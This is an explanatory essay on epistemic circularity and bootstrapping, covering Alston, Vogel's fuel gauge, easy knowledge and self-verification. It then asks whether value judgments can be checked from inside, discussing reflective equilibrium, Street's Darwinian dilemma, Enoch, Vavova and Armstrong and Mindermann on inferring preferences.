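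A story about two people looking at a lake illustrates the other cost. Susan believes that there is a lake in front of her. Sally has the same visual experience but believes that she is in a simulation and that there is no lake. Sally gets by because she always acts as if there were one. If either woman looks again to check her belief, she has the same experience, draws the same conclusion as before, and finds her belief confirmed. Susan realizes that Sally could compile as good a record of confirmed beliefs as she can, and stops believing that her own senses are reliable.

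Lynch and Silva think nobody could blame Susan for this. But if Alston is right, her track record still justifies her in trusting her senses. Susan has read Alston and agrees with him, so she also justifiably believes that she has this justification. So she is refusing to believe something she thinks she has good justification for believing. Lynch and Silva regard this as a kind of hypocrisy, and hypocrisy is blameworthy. Susan cannot be both blameless and blameworthy, so at least one of the assumptions is false, and they consider Alston's a serious candidate.

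A defender of Alston could say that meeting Sally gives Susan a reason to doubt that her argument works, so she no longer justifiably believes that it does. But Susan could have imagined someone like Sally without meeting her. If imagining Sally is enough to raise this doubt, then circular arguments fail for everyone who thinks carefully about them, and only those people are likely to use them.

### Ten readings of a fuel gauge

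The philosopher Jonathan Vogel published an example in 2000 that makes the circle easier to see. Roxanne's car has a reliable fuel gauge, but she has no reason to think it is reliable. She cannot see into the tank and does not remember when she last filled it. *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* (Barnett, 2013) describes a version in which she looks at the gauge once a day for ten days. Each day she believes the reading, notes that it matches the level of fuel, and counts a success. She is *bootstrapping* when she infers that the gauge is reliable from a record of successes built from its own readings.

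The table gives invented readings. Its last column shows the actual fuel levels, which Roxanne never sees, in a case where the gauge is broken and points at random.

| Day | Gauge reading | Roxanne's belief about the tank | Her verdict on the gauge | True level, if the gauge is broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | full | full | correct | ¾ |
| 2 | ¼ | ¼ | correct | ½ |
| 3 | ½ | ½ | correct | ½ |
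| 4 | empty | empty | correct | ¼ |
| 5 | ¾ | ¾ | correct | full |
| 6 | full | full | correct | ¾ |
| 7 | ¼ | ¼ | correct | ½ |
| 8 | ¾ | ¾ | correct | ¼ |
| 9 | ½ | ½ | correct | empty |
| 10 | full | full | correct | full |

Roxanne gives the broken gauge ten out of ten. Someone with a dipstick would give it two, for days 3 and 10, which is about what we would expect if it pointed at random to one of five positions. Roxanne gets her belief about the tank from the gauge and then checks the gauge against that belief, so she is comparing each reading with itself. Any ten readings would have given a perfect score.

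Almost everyone agrees that Roxanne has not learned that her gauge is reliable. It is harder to say where she goes wrong, because each step looks reasonable once one accepts the step before it:

1. On day 1, the tank is full.
2. The gauge reads "full" and the tank is full, so the reading is correct.
3. The readings on the other nine days are correct for the same reason, so the gauge has made no errors in ten days.
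4. A gauge that makes no errors in ten days is probably reliable.

Someone who accepts step 1 but rejects step 2 has to believe that the gauge reads "full" and that the tank is full, while refusing to believe that the reading is correct. For step 3, Barnett calculates that if each reading has a 99.9% chance of being correct, all ten have a 99% chance, so the overall risk stays small here even though many small risks of error can add up to a large one. For step 4, the chance that a gauge pointing at random among five positions would be right ten times in a row is (1/5)¹⁰, or about one in 9.8 million. Someone who believed that the gauge had been right ten times could hardly remain undecided about whether it was reliable.

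Barnett concludes that Roxanne's mistake is in step 1. She should not have believed the gauge on the first day, because she had no reason to think it was reliable.

### Knowledge that comes too easily

Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that Roxanne's case creates a problem for most theories of knowledge. Many of these theories allow a source to give someone knowledge before they know that the source is reliable. Cohen calls this "basic knowledge". The idea is attractive because it explains how children and animals know things, and how anyone begins to acquire knowledge. But anyone with basic knowledge from a source can do what Roxanne did, and come to know that the source is reliable without really testing it. Cohen calls this the problem of easy knowledge.

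The problem can arise from a single observation. Suppose someone sees a red wall and concludes that it is not a white wall under red lighting. The conclusion follows, since a red wall is not white. But a white wall under red lighting would look exactly the same, so looking at the wall does not seem to rule it out.

The obvious remedy is to say that people can't learn anything from a source until they know it is reliable. This is the first of the two assumptions behind the problem of the criterion, and if the second is also true, nobody knows anything. So knowledge seems to be either too easy to get or impossible.

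Some philosophers have looked for a middle way. Coherentists hold that beliefs justify one another as parts of a system, so Roxanne could come to know the fuel level and the gauge's reliability at the same time. Ernest Sosa distinguishes "animal knowledge", which needs only a reliable source, from "reflective knowledge", which also needs a coherent view of why the source is reliable. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, drawing on work by James Van Cleve and Cohen, points out that people could reach either kind of knowledge by following the same steps as before. These theories change when Roxanne's beliefs become knowledge, but they do not require her to do any more checking.

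### Tests that cannot fail

In 2010 the philosopher Michael Titelbaum called procedures like Roxanne's *no-lose investigations*, meaning that a person knows in advance that they can only support the claim under investigation. Roxanne's record had to come out perfect, so she could have written "ten out of ten" before she first looked at the gauge. The checker that approves every output has the same defect.

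Probability theory explains why such a test is worthless. Let R be the claim that the gauge is reliable. For any test, the laws of probability require that

P(R) = P(pass) × P(R given a pass) + P(fail) × P(R given a failure).

The probability of R before the test is thus an average of its possible probabilities afterwards. A pass can raise the probability only if a failure would have lowered it. If a pass is certain, P(pass) is 1 and P(fail) is 0, so a pass leaves the probability of R unchanged.

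Another diagnosis is that Roxanne's belief is not *sensitive* to the truth, because she would still have believed the gauge was reliable if it had been broken. Some philosophers have made sensitivity a condition of all knowledge, but this seems to demand too much. Someone who leaves an ice cube on a hot pavement knows an hour later that it has melted, even though they would have believed this if, by some fluke, it had not. The diagnosis based on no-lose investigations avoids this difficulty because it applies to tests and does not require all knowledge to come from tests.

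A ban on no-lose investigations would stop Roxanne from concluding on day 10 that the gauge is reliable, but it would not by itself stop her from believing the gauge on day 1. Barnett thinks this is not enough, because if she may believe each reading, she ends up with ten beliefs that together make the gauge's reliability almost certain, yet she may not accept that it is reliable. He therefore proposes a rule for the first day. Before hearing from a source, one should work out its *expected reliability*, an average of how reliable it might be, weighted by the probability of each possibility. In normal cases, one should then have that much confidence in what the source says.

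Suppose Roxanne thinks her fuel gauge is equally likely to be perfect or to point at random, and considers all five fuel levels equally likely each day. A perfect gauge is always right and a random one is right one time in five, so the expected reliability is ½ × 100% + ½ × 20% = 60%. When the gauge reads "full", she should be 60% confident that the tank is full. She learns nothing about the gauge from the reading, because a perfect gauge and a random one are equally likely to read "full". After ten days of readings, she should still think the gauge is as likely to be perfect as random.

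If she were 80% confident in each reading instead, she would already be bootstrapping, though less obviously. Over a long series, a perfect gauge gets every reading right and a random gauge gets about 20% of them right. She could expect 80% of the readings to be right only if she were 75% confident that the gauge was perfect. She would have raised her confidence in the gauge from 50% to 75% without any evidence, by trusting the readings too much.

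### Asking a source about itself

Reid's suspect is asked about his own reliability, but Roxanne never asks the gauge whether it is reliable, and could not. Barnett calls asking a source directly about its own reliability *self-verification*. It differs from bootstrapping because the source might answer "no".

Barnett illustrates this with an island of knights, who always answer correctly, and fools, who answer at random. Suppose 80 visitors each ask one islander, "Are you a knight?", and half of the islanders they ask are knights. All 40 knights say yes, and so do about 20 of the 40 fools. Of the 60 islanders who say yes, 40 are knights. A "yes" is therefore some evidence that the islander is a knight, and should raise the visitor's confidence from one-half to two-thirds.

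An islander's claim to be a knight is weaker evidence than his word about someone else. Suppose each visitor also asks whether a certain neighbour is a knight, and half of these neighbours are. The knights say yes about 20 neighbours and are always right. The fools also say yes about 20, but are right about only 10. So of the 40 neighbours the islanders call knights, 30 are knights, or three-quarters. Fools are wrong about themselves no more often than about others. But a fool who is wrong about himself always claims to be a knight, whereas a fool who is wrong about a neighbour may also mistake a knight for a fool.

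Keith DeRose used a similar idea in 1992 to defend Descartes, who had tried to show by careful reasoning that careful reasoning can be trusted. DeRose pointed out that reason might have undermined itself, so the fact that it did not gives us some reason to trust it. Barnett thinks this reply is too weak to answer Descartes's doubt that an evil demon might have designed his faculties to go wrong.

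To represent the demon, we can add knaves to the island, who always answer incorrectly. Suppose an islander is equally likely to be a knight, a fool or a knave, and a visitor asks whether he is a knight. Out of ten of each, 10 knights, 5 fools and 10 knaves will say yes. A "yes" therefore raises the probability that he is a knight from one-third to 40%, but it raises the probability that he is a knave by the same amount. The islander's expected reliability was 50% before the answer and is still 50%. For the same reason, Reid's question is useless when the man is either honest or a liar.

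### Two faculties that can disagree

Outside philosophy, people rarely rely on a gauge the way Roxanne does. Bondy notes that drivers check their gauges without meaning to, because they notice the needle fall as they drive and rise when they fill the tank. If it stayed at "full" for 500 miles, they would stop trusting it. Their test uses the gauge, but also their memory of the journey and knowledge of how engines work, which could have conflicted with the readings.

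A second look at the goldfinch is also a better test than Roxanne's, because it would often contradict the first if eyesight produced beliefs at random. Alvin Goldman has similarly argued that we would notice if vision were randomly unreliable, because it would give us masses of inconsistent beliefs. But a second look cannot reveal a consistent error, such as seeing every green thing as grey, because it would repeat the error.

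Using two faculties makes the test stricter. Suppose a person counts the coins in a bowl that always holds one to five, first by sight and then by touch with their eyes closed. The person initially assumes that each sense is equally likely to be perfect or to produce random counts, independently of the other, so the probability that both are perfect is 25%. The two counts always agree if both senses are perfect, and agree one time in five otherwise. After one agreement, the probability that both are perfect rises to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2), or 62.5%. After agreements in ten separate trials, the probability that either sense is producing random counts is about one in three million. A single disagreement would have shown that at least one sense was faulty, but not which one.

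The calculation leaves out the possibility that both faculties go wrong together. Suppose the person also gives a 1% chance to a common fault that makes sight and touch produce the same wrong count every time, and still gives a 25% chance to both being perfect. The ten agreements rule out random counting as before, but they cannot distinguish the common fault from perfect faculties, since both predict perfect agreement. The probability of the common fault rises from 1% to 1/26, or nearly 4%. Sally's simulation would be a fault of this kind, because it would produce both what she sees and what she feels.

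The person also has to remember the first count while making the second, and needs reasoning to compare them. The test takes both of these faculties for granted. They could test memory against written notes, but they would have to read the notes by sight. Alston's result therefore still holds: the circle has become larger, but it has not gone away. What has changed is that a larger circle can contain tests that might fail. People who already give their faculties some trust can learn a great deal from such tests, while people who give them none cannot learn anything. (It is a separate question whether moral judgment has any second faculty to serve as a check of this kind.)

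### Trusting oneself anyway

Even if nobody can show from a neutral starting point that their faculties are reliable, it may still be reasonable to trust them. Philosophers and other writers have tried to explain why.

*Externalists* hold that a belief can be justified by something the believer cannot detect from the inside. According to reliabilism, the best-known version, people with good eyesight are justified in trusting it even if they cannot defend that trust, so the problem of the criterion does not arise. This fits the way we think about children, who know where their toys are but have no view about the reliability of vision. But an adult who wonders which sources to trust learns only that it is fine to rely on a source if it is reliable. Vogel and Richard Fumerton add that the theory is too permissive. Since Roxanne's gauge and induction are in fact reliable, it would allow each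 to be used to justify itself. Fumerton calls the use of perception to justify perception "blatant, indeed pathetic, circularity", and rejects externalism for allowing it.

Barnett suggests a more limited trust, in which people may rely on their own faculties without first having evidence that they are reliable, but may not rely on external sources such as gauges and other people in the same way. Roxanne's procedure would then be wrong, but using perception to check perception could be legitimate. Reid denied that a faculty deserves this privilege merely because it is one's own, so Barnett has to explain why it does. He would also need a way to classify things like hearing aids, which people hear through but don't think of as sources to consult. In the 2013 paper he only sketches the proposal and leaves its defence to other work.

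Crispin Wright developed a different answer in 2004 from Ludwig Wittgenstein's last notebooks. Wittgenstein compared certain propositions to the hinges of a door, which must stay in place for the door to turn. A historian examining a document, for example, has to take for granted that the world has existed for more than five minutes. Wittgenstein seems to have thought that hinges are not the kind of thing anyone can know or justify. Wright treats them, and they would include "My senses are reliable", as ordinary claims that may be true or false. He argues that we have an *entitlement* to accept them, which is a justification that does not require evidence.

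Wright mainly argues that inquiry would be impossible without such assumptions. Duncan Pritchard objects that this shows only that making them is practical. Sceptics need not deny that, since they claim that we have no reason to think the assumptions are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that entitlement does not clearly solve the problem of easy knowledge either. Once people are entitled to rely on their senses, nothing in Wright's account seems to stop them from compiling a circular track record and gaining further justification from it.

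Richard Foley, in *Intellectual Trust in Oneself and Others* (2001), accepts that no argument can remove the need for trust. On his view, people are rational if their beliefs stand up to their own most searching criticism, by standards they still accept after careful reflection. Meeting this standard does not guarantee that most of their beliefs are true. Foley also argues that self-trust commits people to trusting others to some degree, since they acquired many of their beliefs from other people, whose faculties and surroundings are much like theirs. Careless or inconsistent people would find his standard hard to meet, but someone with a sufficiently thorough delusion might meet it. Foley can consistently reply that such a person is rational but mistaken, but then passing one's own scrutiny does not show that one's faculties are reliable. The standard also does not help people with good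 evidence that they are anti-experts, since their scrutiny may be part of what goes wrong.

Yudkowsky is more concerned with what to do than with whether one is entitled to do it. In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, an essay on Read the Sequences, he asks whether he should trust his own brain, and treats this as an ordinary question to be answered by looking at how well his brain works on different problems and how natural selection produced it. He finds some reason to doubt it, since his ancestors evolved on the savanna and did not need to do mathematics, and some reason to trust it, since natural selection would have quickly removed brains that were hopeless at learning from experience. He has to use his brain to examine all this, but he sees no alternative, because even if he decided to trust a computer program instead, his brain would be making that decision.

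Yudkowsky distinguishes this from refusing to examine an assumption. Suppose a sheet of paper states that everything on it is true and that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. People who accept the sheet without question have no way to discover their mistake. But if they ask how the writing could have come to match the facts about helium, they will find no plausible answer. By contrast, Yudkowsky can at least outline how evolution could have produced brains that form fairly accurate beliefs.

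Yudkowsky's essay also contains the best objection to his view. He imagines creatures who believe that the more often something has happened, the less likely it is to happen again. Their predictions keep failing. When someone asks why they keep using this rule, they answer that it has never worked before. By their own standards this is an excellent reason, so examining their own reasoning does not correct the error. Their case is extreme, but starting assumptions affect everyone's conclusions. Suppose that 3 of the first 9 balls drawn from an urn are red. Someone who initially considered every proportion of red balls equally likely should give the next ball a 4/11 chance of being red. Someone who knew that the urn started with 10 red and 10 white balls should say 7/11, because 7 of the 11 remaining balls are red. The draws alone do not determine which of them is right.

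Yudkowsky grants that most possible minds would be wrong even if their beliefs fit together perfectly. He replies that human minds are not a random sample, because natural selection shaped them. This is a good reason for people who already accept biology, but they learned biology by using the faculties in question. His advice to examine one's own reasoning as severely as possible is still useful, because people who follow it will find some errors that people who exempt their reasoning will miss. But they will find only errors that their present reasoning can recognize, and they cannot tell by using that reasoning how many remain.

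Gordon Worley, who has written about the problem of the criterion on the internet forum LessWrong, argues that because no evidence can settle where to begin, people adopt the assumptions that help them do what they care about. In his 1993 book, Alston defended the related view that it is practically rational to keep using ways of forming beliefs that are firmly established in our lives, because they would be very hard to replace and we could not defend the replacements any better. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he later gave up this argument.

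An appeal to purpose explains why people with different aims can reasonably demand different amounts of evidence. A walker may trust a forecast that a pilot would want to check. But whether an assumption serves a purpose is a question of fact. A pilot who trusts an altimeter because it helps the plane land safely has to know that the plane has landed safely before, and learns this by looking, remembering and reasoning. People's purposes can determine which errors they most need to avoid, but people still need their faculties to find out whether they are avoiding those errors.

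## Can value judgments be checked from inside?

A nurse gives a patient twice the prescribed dose of a drug. The patient is unharmed, and only one colleague notices. When their manager asks the colleague whether anything went wrong on the shift, the colleague has to choose between telling the truth and protecting the nurse.

Suppose two advice programs handle questions like this. Program A ranks honesty above loyalty and advises telling the manager, while Program B has the opposite ranking and advises keeping quiet. Each program checks its advice against its own ranking. In ten cases where the two values conflict, each approves all ten of its own answers and would reject all ten of the other's. If there is one right ranking, at least one program is wrong in all ten cases, but you can't tell which from the scores because both are perfect. As a test of the ranking itself, each check is a no-lose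 investigation, like Roxanne's test of her fuel gauge.

Both checks are quick because the program only looks up two words in a list, so the obstacle is not a missing algorithm. Rice's theorem is about what programs compute, and Gödel's theorems are about what formal theories prove, so neither bears on whether honesty matters more than loyalty. A moral code could consist of the single rule "do whatever the oldest person in the room wants". If that person answers questions truthfully, a simple program could check every action against the rule without ever abstaining, but it would have nothing to check the rule itself against.

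### From "is" to "ought"

Facts alone don't provide the missing comparison. In 1740 the Scottish philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morality move from statements about what *is* the case to statements about what *ought* to be, without explaining how the second kind follow from the first. Programs A and B can agree about the dose, the patient and the manager's question, and that hiding mistakes makes further mistakes more likely. But "The colleague should tell the manager" follows from these facts only with a further premise, such as "people ought to do whatever makes mistakes less likely". That premise is a value judgment, and B can reject it or hold that loyalty outweighs it.

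Hume's gap leaves open whether there are moral facts. *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street, 2006) describes "value naturalists", who hold that facts about value are natural facts, much as water is H₂O. If goodness were the reduction of suffering, someone could check a claim about goodness by measuring suffering. But A's designers and B's designers might identify goodness with different natural properties. Chemists can test their claim about water by splitting it into hydrogen and oxygen, but philosophers have not agreed on a comparable test for goodness.

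### Errors that a system can find by its own standards

An internal check can still find many mistakes in value judgments. Suppose B defends keeping quiet by saying that the patient came to no harm. If the patient's chart records a night of vomiting, B's own standards require it to withdraw that reason. Or suppose A, which ranks honesty first, has also advised someone to pretend to like a birthday present. A has contradicted itself and must change either the advice or the ranking, though the contradiction does not determine which.

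People can also discover that their judgments depend on something they consider irrelevant. Vavova's *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking* discusses studies in which people preferred job candidates with stereotypically white names to those with stereotypically black names, although their CVs were otherwise identical. A recruiter who thinks race has no place in hiring should therefore distrust her feeling that Emily is a better candidate than Lakisha. She learns from outside statistics that she is failing to meet her own standard.

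Other judgments can seem to conflict when people reflect on them. Most people think it permissible to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but wrong to push one person in front of it to save five. Many also think it makes no moral difference whether someone kills by pulling a lever or by pushing. They cannot consistently hold all three opinions unless they find another moral difference between the cases.

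### Reflective equilibrium

Moral philosophers usually check value judgments from inside by a method called *reflective equilibrium*. The encyclopedia.com entry *Reflective Equilibrium* traces it to Nelson Goodman, who wrote about logic in 1955 and did not use the name. Goodman held that we justify an inference by showing that it follows a valid rule, and justify the rule by showing that it fits the inferences we accept. We change a rule if it leads to an inference we can't accept, and we give up an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to change.

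John Rawls named the method and applied it to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes how it works:

1. Start with considered judgments, which people make confidently when they are well informed, calm and have nothing to gain from the answer.
2. Look for principles that would explain these judgments and extend them to new cases.
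3. Where a principle and a judgment conflict, revise one of them.
4. Continue until they agree.

In the "narrow" version, people make only small changes to their initial judgments. In the "wide" version, which Rawls preferred, they also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against each, and what they know from fields such as psychology and economics, and they may revise any of their views as a result.

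Program A might start with "never deceive anyone", consider a family hiding a refugee from the secret police, and settle on "never deceive people who are entitled to the truth". Program B might start with "never betray a friend" and add an exception for friends who are planning a murder. Each program has improved its principles by its own standards. But A and B may still disagree about the nurse, and each may now have a coherent set of principles and judgments to support its answer.

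The philosopher Richard Brandt objected in 1979 that nobody had given a reason to think that people's most firmly held judgments are the most credible. If they are not, the method may only turn prejudices into a coherent fiction. Later critics pointed out that someone could calmly and confidently judge that killing people at random is morally required, and Rawls's conditions would count this as a considered judgment.

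Defenders reply that the justification comes from the whole process of reflection, which will remove most such judgments. If one survives, they compare the person who holds it to a scientist who follows proper procedure but reaches unreasonable results because of a strong commitment to creationism. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the creationist's beliefs conflict with rocks and fossils that other people can examine, while someone who believes in random killing need not be wrong about anything observable.

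The method's advocates do not claim that every judgment it supports is correct. T. M. Scanlon, one of its best-known defenders, writes that we can accept that someone has carried it out conscientiously without accepting that the resulting principles are justified. When people reach different results, he recommends that they review the choices that led to the difference and ask which they would now revise.

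Reflective equilibrium is not a general procedure either. Rawls doubted that anyone could consider every relevant principle and argument, and he accepted that the outcome might depend on the initial judgments and the course of reflection. A 2015 study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman supports him. It found that the order and wording of moral problems affected professional philosophers' answers, and that neither expertise nor reflection reduced the effect. Beisbart, Betz and Brun offer a formal model of the method in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (2021), and observe that there had been almost no earlier attempts to formalize it.

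Norman Daniels, who developed the method after Rawls, made it a better test by requiring that the background theories supporting a principle not rest on the same judgments as the principle itself. Suppose someone believes that nobody should be very badly off, adopts a theory of free will because it fits this belief, and then cites the theory as further support for the belief. The theory adds no support, though it would add some if the person had adopted it for unrelated reasons.

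### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Street argues that such agreement is worth little if the same cause distorted all the judgments from the beginning. Her target is *realism* about value, the view that some claims about what is good or right are true whatever attitudes anyone has, even after full reflection. Her argument has five steps:

1. Natural selection has strongly influenced people's values. Ancestors who saw danger as a reason to approach, or kinship as a reason to attack, left few descendants. People almost everywhere think they have reasons to stay alive, to help their children and to return favours.
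2. Realists must either deny or accept that this influence is related to the independent truths about value.
3. If they deny it, selection pushed people's values in directions that had nothing to do with the truth. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. Unless people were extraordinarily lucky, most of their value judgments are probably false.
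4. If realists accept a relation, the natural explanation is that our ancestors survived better because they could recognize truths about value. This is a scientific hypothesis, and Street thinks it loses to a simpler one. Valuing one's children leads people to feed and protect them, which helps the children survive whether or not the judgment "I ought to protect my children" is true.
5. Realists therefore have no good account of how human values are related to the truth.

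Street thinks evolution shaped basic tendencies rather than complete moral opinions, and that these tendencies influenced the judgments people later formed. One example is a chimpanzee's apparent sense that a favour calls for a favour in return. If humans had evolved more like lions, she suggests, males might often feel called on to kill another male's offspring, and females might not hold it against them. She admits that the evolutionary details are speculative and says her conclusion is conditional on their being roughly right.

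A realist who chooses step 3 may reply that people have corrected their evolved tendencies by reasoning about them. Street agrees that reflection has changed human values a great deal, but argues that people can assess one value judgment only by relying on others, which selection also influenced. Reflective equilibrium would therefore use contaminated judgments to assess other contaminated judgments. Street finds it implausible that most value judgments are false, so she rejects the realism that leads to that conclusion.

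### Enoch's third factor

Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, sees the problem as explaining a correlation. If realism is true and people know something about value, then their beliefs about value match the independent truths reasonably well. Realists like Enoch cannot explain this match by saying that the truths caused the beliefs, because they think such truths have no causal effects. They also cannot say that the beliefs determine the truths.

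Two things can also be correlated because each is related to a third. Two clocks may agree because the same person set them both, although neither affects the other. Enoch's third factor is survival or reproductive success, or whatever else evolution "aims" at, which he assumes is "at least somewhat good". Selection led people to value what promotes survival. If survival is good, the things that promote it usually have some value too. People's beliefs about value therefore tend to match the truth, even though selection never favoured a belief for being true.

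This explains the correlation only for someone who already accepts that survival is good, and selection would have led people to accept this whether or not it was true. Street calls such replies "trivially question-begging". Her lion-like humans could similarly assume that spreading one's own genes is good, and conclude that evolution gave them reliable beliefs about the value of killing other males' offspring. Enoch's account may still succeed as a defence of realism, since it shows that realists can explain the correlation without contradicting themselves or biology, but people can't use it to check whether they evolved to value the right things.

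### What would count as evidence of error?

Vavova replies to Street by separating two principles that Street's argument might rely on. The first is that people may keep a belief only if they have a good reason to think it is true. To exclude answers like Enoch's, that reason has to be independent of the beliefs in question. But perceptual beliefs also fail this test, and anyone who gave them up would lose the evidence for evolution too. If Street's argument relies on this principle, it doesn't need its evolutionary premise, and it leads to a general scepticism that Street never intended.

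The other principle is that people may not keep a belief if they have a good reason to think it is *mistaken*. Vavova accepts this principle, but it requires the critic to prove that evolution led people into error. To do that, the critic has to show that the beliefs that helped our ancestors reproduce differ from the true ones, which requires some idea of what the true ones are. For example, someone may think that evolution made people suspicious of those who look different, and that racial discrimination is wrong. Together these are evidence that evolution distorted a moral belief, but the second is a moral premise. If the critic may assume it, a realist may assume that pain is bad and survival is good, and then evolution seems to have got a good deal right. Vavova argues that if nobody may assume anything about morality, nobody can tell how likely people are to be wrong about it.

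She concludes that the more beliefs a debunking argument attacks, the weaker it is likely to be, because it leaves people with less to judge it by. The same applies to disagreement. Someone who shares most of our moral views but disagrees about abortion gives us a much stronger reason to reconsider than a psychopath who disagrees with us about everything.

A defender of Street can answer that people sometimes know a method is bad without knowing any of the right answers. Someone who picks the year of an ancient battle by spinning a roulette wheel is probably wrong, and we can tell without looking up the year. If selection shaped people's values independently of moral truth, as the wheel picks a year independently of history, those values are probably wrong too. But we know roughly how many years are possible for the battle and that only one is right. To judge morality the same way, we would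 need some idea of which moral codes might be true and how likely each is. Vavova's reply therefore blocks the claim that most moral beliefs are probably false. People still lack independent evidence that their moral beliefs are true, and whether that matters depends on whether one may trust a source without such evidence.

### Are values worse off than perception?

Alston and his critics disagreed over the same question when they debated whether people may use their senses to show that their senses are reliable. Anyone who lets people start from what they see has little reason to forbid them to start from "pain is bad", and a demand for independent support first cannot be met for either. A common reply to Street extends the parallel to judgments about what one has reason to believe. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a course handout, presents it as the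 claim that if her argument refutes realism about reasons for action, it also refutes realism about reasons for belief, which is much harder to give up. Vavova adds that someone who distrusts all judgments about reasons for belief cannot offer the argument as a reason to believe anything.

So neither values nor perception can escape the circle. But the circle around perception contains better tests, for at least three reasons.

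People who trust their senses can use them to learn why those senses are reliable. An animal that fails to see a predator is likely to be eaten, so the usual explanation of how eyes evolved implies that vision is often accurate. The usual explanation of moral feelings is that they helped people cooperate, which works equally well if the feelings match no independent truth. To argue that moral feelings are reliable, a moral realist has to add a moral premise, as Enoch does, and people with different values could add a different one.

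Factual mistakes also tend to have effects that people notice whatever they believe. A man who misjudges where the table is will walk into it. But if he is wrong to rank loyalty above honesty, he may never see anything he recognizes as a failure. Other people may suffer, but he will count this as evidence against his ranking only if he already thinks their suffering matters enough.

Finally, moral judgment has no clear equivalent of checking sight by touch. People can compare their reactions to particular cases with general principles or with other people's opinions, and these often conflict, as in the trolley problem. Such comparisons have some value, but upbringing and evolution may have biased the reactions, principles and opinions in the same direction, just as one fault could affect both counts of the same coins.

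### If reflection settles what is correct

These difficulties arise from the realist assumption that a value judgment has to match something independent of the person who makes it. Antirealists reject this assumption. On one *constructivist* view that Street describes, a person has a reason to do something if, in reflective equilibrium, they would judge that they have that reason. Reflection then determines which values are correct for that person, rather than imperfectly detecting independent values, so an internal check is the right kind of check.

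Evolution is less threatening on this view, because it helped make people the valuers they are and there is no separate truth for it to lead them away from. Programs A and B may also both be right. If each would keep its ranking after full reflection, honesty comes first for A and loyalty for B, and their perfect scores no longer conflict.

Constructivists can still say that people make mistakes, because what people value now may differ from what they would value after reflection. Suppose the nurse's colleague approves of covering for friends but would stop approving after thinking about what patients are owed. The colleague then already has an unrecognized reason to tell the manager. This is hard to find out because nobody can complete the reflection that the wide version of the method requires. The colleague has to predict the result and may be wrong. If different courses of reflection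 would lead the same person to different results, constructivists also have to explain which result counts, and why being persuaded by an argument is reflection while being brainwashed is not.

If the correct values for a program are the ones it would eventually settle on, then "this program would settle on honesty" is a claim about what a program does, and no algorithm can decide every such claim. On this view, undecidability, which seemed irrelevant to values, also applies to claims about a program's values.

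Many people will find this kind of constructivism unacceptable because it implies that if someone would still approve of random killing after complete and well-informed reflection, the approval is correct for that person. Other people could condemn a killer who holds this view by their own standards and try to stop the killings. But realists think they should also be able to say that the killer has made a mistake, which this kind of constructivism rules out.

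### Goals and mistakes in the same behaviour

A constructivist who hopes to learn what people really value cannot rely only on studying what they do. People act against their own values when they are tired, misinformed or biased, so an observer has to work out both what they want and how well they pursue it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot separate the two.

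They describe a person by a *reward function* R, which scores each action in each situation, and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill, bias and irrationality. Let π be what the person would do in every possible situation. An observer who knows π looks for a planner and reward function such that p(R) = π.

Suppose one such pair is a rational planner p with goal R. Reverse every score to get −R, and define a planner −p that treats any reward function as p would treat its opposite. Then

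(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π.

Someone who always chooses tea over coffee may like tea and be good at getting what they like. Or they may hate tea and be so perverse that they always choose what they like least. More observation won't help, because both descriptions fit every choice the person would ever make. Asking won't help either, since answering is also behaviour, and the perverse tea-hater would give the same answers as the tea-lover.

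Any reward function can fit any behaviour if the planner is strange enough. Armstrong and Mindermann treat this as a case of Hume's gap, with behaviour as the "is" and the person's goals as the "ought". The practical consequences could be serious. Using an earlier theorem, they show that whatever an assistant does for the person, its loss under some possible reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

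Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same data by preferring the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function. Turning (p, R) into (−p, −R) takes only two minus signs, so the two descriptions are almost equally long. Some useless descriptions are also very short once one has described the behaviour itself:

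- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces π whatever the reward function is.
- The person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do, so they never make a mistake.
- The person wants to avoid everything they do, and always fails.

A realistic description would need much more detail, such as how far an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore expect the realistic pair to be more complex than the useless ones, but this is a conjecture they support with informal arguments.

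Critics of that conjecture argue that the useless descriptions are short only if one already has a short description of π, and that the shortest description of what a person does may consist of their actual goals and how they pursue them. A search for the simplest description would then find the realistic pair first. But the shortest description of human behaviour might instead be about neurons and never mention goals.

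The reply also gives little help in choosing between R and −R. If the minus signs add ten binary digits to the program, the usual way of weighting theories by simplicity makes the reversed pair about a thousand times less probable, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. But the number of extra digits depends on the programming language. The difference may disappear in a language where "choose the lowest score" is as basic as "choose the highest" and a list of dislikes is as short as a list of likes.

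People nevertheless agree fairly often about what others want and when they are being foolish. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share some *normative assumptions*, meaning beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, which they did not learn from observation alone. With a few such assumptions, an observer might work out the rest from behaviour. For example, the observer could first assume that people are roughly rational, then adjust the planner to fit their repeated errors. But someone has to choose the assumptions, and people's judgments about rationality vary between cultures and even with the order of the questions.

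Looking inside the system can also help separate what it wants from what it believes. Suppose Alice has a full house in a poker game against Bob, who can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting very confidently, but Alice calls. She may want the money and have calculated that Bob probably doesn't have the tens. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think his confidence means he has them. If Alice were a program, her code might show whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether she calls when she expects to win or when she expects to lose.

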